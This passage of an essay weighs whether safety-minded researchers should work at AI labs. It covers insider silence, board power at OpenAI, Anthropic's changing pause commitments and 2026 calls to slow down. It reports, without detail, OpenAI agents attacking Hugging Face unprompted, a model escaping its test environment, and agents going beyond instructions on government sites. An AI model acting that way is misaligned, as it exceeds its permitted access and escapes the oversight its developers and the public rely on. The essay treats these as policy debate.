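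This is a good answer to the moral charge, but insiders may still be punished for speaking out. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind later said in a public discussion that large companies let employees speak to journalists only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines. An employee who kept saying on podcasts that the world should stop building this technology would probably lose permission to appear. The researcher thought it right to "cooperate" with such rules, and accepted that listeners might get a misleading impression, because public appearances were a small part of what the researcher could achieve at the company.

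The critic in that discussion thought the drawbacks were much too great, because alignment researchers who sound cheerful in public help convince people that experts have the situation under control. And if a company won't let its researchers say that the race is dangerous, it probably won't listen when they ask it to delay a launch. The DeepMind researcher replied that people in a big company don't all think alike, and that its press officers don't decide about launches. That's true, but it also means that an insider who wins over one team still knows little about what senior managers will do in a crisis.

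Some of the silence is self-censorship by employees. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, often with nothing specific to be afraid of. At one point, this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI but was still scared of annoying people enough to get fired.

Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write what he wanted. He has argued publicly for restraining AI development while working there, so people who join an AI company don't always have to stay silent. But Carlsmith was already a well-known writer, and a less prominent applicant might not get the same terms.

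Money can also affect what insiders are willing to say. A reader of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company when an honest judgement that a model was unsafe could cost him huge sums. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave and can afford for the shares to lose value, but he admits that some risk of bias remains.

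### Joining in spite of the danger

Carlsmith's decision to work at Anthropic is a useful test because he accepts so much of the case against it. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and the only good reason for any developer to attempt superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and that he could be right to work there even if it didn't. One reader thought his post read like a full justification for turning the job down, and suggested he work towards an international treaty instead.

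The worked example compares joining a lab with doing nothing, but the reader's suggestion shows that it should also consider other work the researcher could do. If the same researcher could remove 0.3 points of risk by working on a treaty, taking a lab job that removes 0.2 is a mistake, even though it does some good. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that far more money goes into making the race turn out well than into stopping it, so even people who think stopping it is less likely to succeed may do more good by working on that. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he doesn't want to rely on it alone, because a pause helps most if somebody uses the time to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks people inside a lab can promote restraint, for example by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the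 race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

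## What participation has achieved so far

### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI, and less from the money. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion at its launch in 2015, so it would almost certainly have carried on without the grant. The grant is therefore a fairly good test of how useful a board seat is.

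The board's power was tested in November 2023, two years after Karnofsky had left it. Its six members included Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-led its research on aligning superintelligence. On 17 November, they and two other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

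OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out, because the staff could take most of the company's value elsewhere. The directors also had less day-to-day influence than their position suggests. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Lawyers who reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Without the safety-minded directors, Altman would probably have kept his job and run the company much as he did anyway.

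In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning superintelligence, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. The episode fits Grace's suspicion that people overrate having an ally in a job, since even a public promise from management did not get the team what it needed.

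At least one researcher changed OpenAI more by leaving than by working there. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such agreements after a public outcry, but Kokotajlo had this leverage only because he had worked there.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

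At first, Anthropic tried not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by several months at most, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first.

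Anthropic's position had changed by March 2024, when it advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most of the common tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now defends being in front. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good safety practices because they help to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

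Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the promise, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

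Anthropic dropped its commitment to safety pauses in February 2026. The company told Business Insider that competition had increased and effective regulation was lacking, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In a post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that it might be impossible for any company to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that it was not currently possible to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

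The promises that remain depend on competitors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company must delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
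- **All its competitors are careful.** If every developer at that level can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when waiting would disadvantage it least, or when everyone else is already careful. It has made no firm promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the case that most worries people. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it would be free to do that without a policy.

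Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some asked why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't keep its own.

The policy had effects while it lasted. Anthropic says that it built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply, and switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union began to require them. Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the evaluators now called METR had been promoting such policies themselves. Still, it is easier to ask companies for a policy once one of them has shown that it can work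 under one.

Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. In practice, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

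The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research soon mattered too. Anthropic would consider it met if, for example, it saw or expected progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration was likely. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

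METR could make this estimate because Anthropic, a company founded to be careful, gave it internal data. METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, saying that it might speed up competitors.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The heads of the leading labs began to call for slower progress in September 2026, after several troubling events that summer. In July, news broke that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

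Altman was already considering a slowdown when Amodei made his appeal. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. He did so after resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about escaped agents. Amodei's essay appeared the next day. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, responded that "Dario is right".

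Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
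2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the argument for saving delay until later, and Amodei, who heads a leading lab, thinks that the time for it has now come.

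OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause became public on 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

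Three days later, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This is that autumn's clearest example of insiders changing a decision. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down, so OpenAI might have delayed the model even if its researchers had said less.

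Trump was not persuaded. He agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

On 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company had recently paused releases of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse.

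Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

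### Is it enough?

In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His waiting period would gain much less. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

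Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives similar figures. He expects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He expects that postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Gould and Bostock used the group's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

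Lifland welcomes the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about pausing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary too. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to it.

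Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. American companies might find a year or two for it by slowing down together, but they can't find a decade, however responsible they are. The statistician Olle Häggström doubts that slowing down is enough at all. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading the second essay.

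### Did safety people speed AI up?

Critics think participation had already done a lot of harm. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how people working on alignment helped build the systems that started the AI boom. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a 2025 post, makes a related case about the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

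Amodei, who argued that alignment research needed stronger language models, led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. He, Christiano, Leike and others also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They developed it as alignment research, but it also made models much more useful. OpenAI's testers preferred a small model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

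A third example is WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Its developers presented it partly as a safety project, since a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined the work. Someone close to it later described ChatGPT as WebGPT without web access.

Christiano replies that human feedback was not very important to ChatGPT's success, and that OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training on good examples of dialogue. The essay argues that this is hard to reconcile with the testers' preferences. It also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was trained without human feedback and often behaved very strangely. This is good evidence that the technique made chatbots better, but it doesn't show how soon someone with no interest in safety would have used it.

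Grace admits to once downvoting a post that criticised the community's attitude to the AI companies, apparently out of fear that the post would alienate OpenAI, and is now horrified by this. This is some evidence that wanting access kept people quiet. But Grace isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and admits to being unable to do the large-scale reasoning needed to judge this reliably. The essay's stronger claim is that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power.

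Defenders of the labs can point to 2026, when Amodei and Altman asked for slower progress. Thousands of people had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and no leading lab stopped. Amodei and Altman were much harder than those signatories to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to technology. They had a great deal of money to lose, and they could give evidence from inside the labs, which people who had stayed out could not. Amodei says Anthropic began from the theory that a company run carefully enough could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. He admits to many mistakes but thinks the company's record supports the strategy.

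But the danger had also become much more obvious by then. Agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies, and voters had turned against AI. The lab leaders' authority can also weaken the case for restraint, as when Amodei says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. If the labs made these dangers arrive sooner, they are now warning partly about the effects of their own work.

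One critic estimated the acceleration due to Anthropic at three to five months. Gould and Bostock's 37 days would offset between a quarter and two fifths of that, or between half and four fifths if a day with very powerful systems is worth two earlier ones, as Christiano once guessed. These fractions are rough and depend heavily on guesses. The critic's figure could easily be several times too high or too low, and the comparison leaves out the value of safety research and of the policies other companies copied.

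The estimated effect of participation also depends on whether we imagine one team absent or several. Suppose three safety-minded teams could each have released something like ChatGPT within a month of one another, and everyone else needed two more years. Each team could truthfully say that dropping out would have delayed the release by a month at most, although together the three brought it forward by two years. *What just happened?* makes this complaint without the numbers, arguing that the most likely "someone else" was often another group of researchers who also said they were doing it for safety. However, Google had demonstrated a conversational model in 2021 and hadn't released it widely. If Google would have done so by 2023 anyway, the two years shrink to a few months. If it would have held the model back until a competitor released one, the critics are right that safety-minded groups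 brought forward a large part of the boom.
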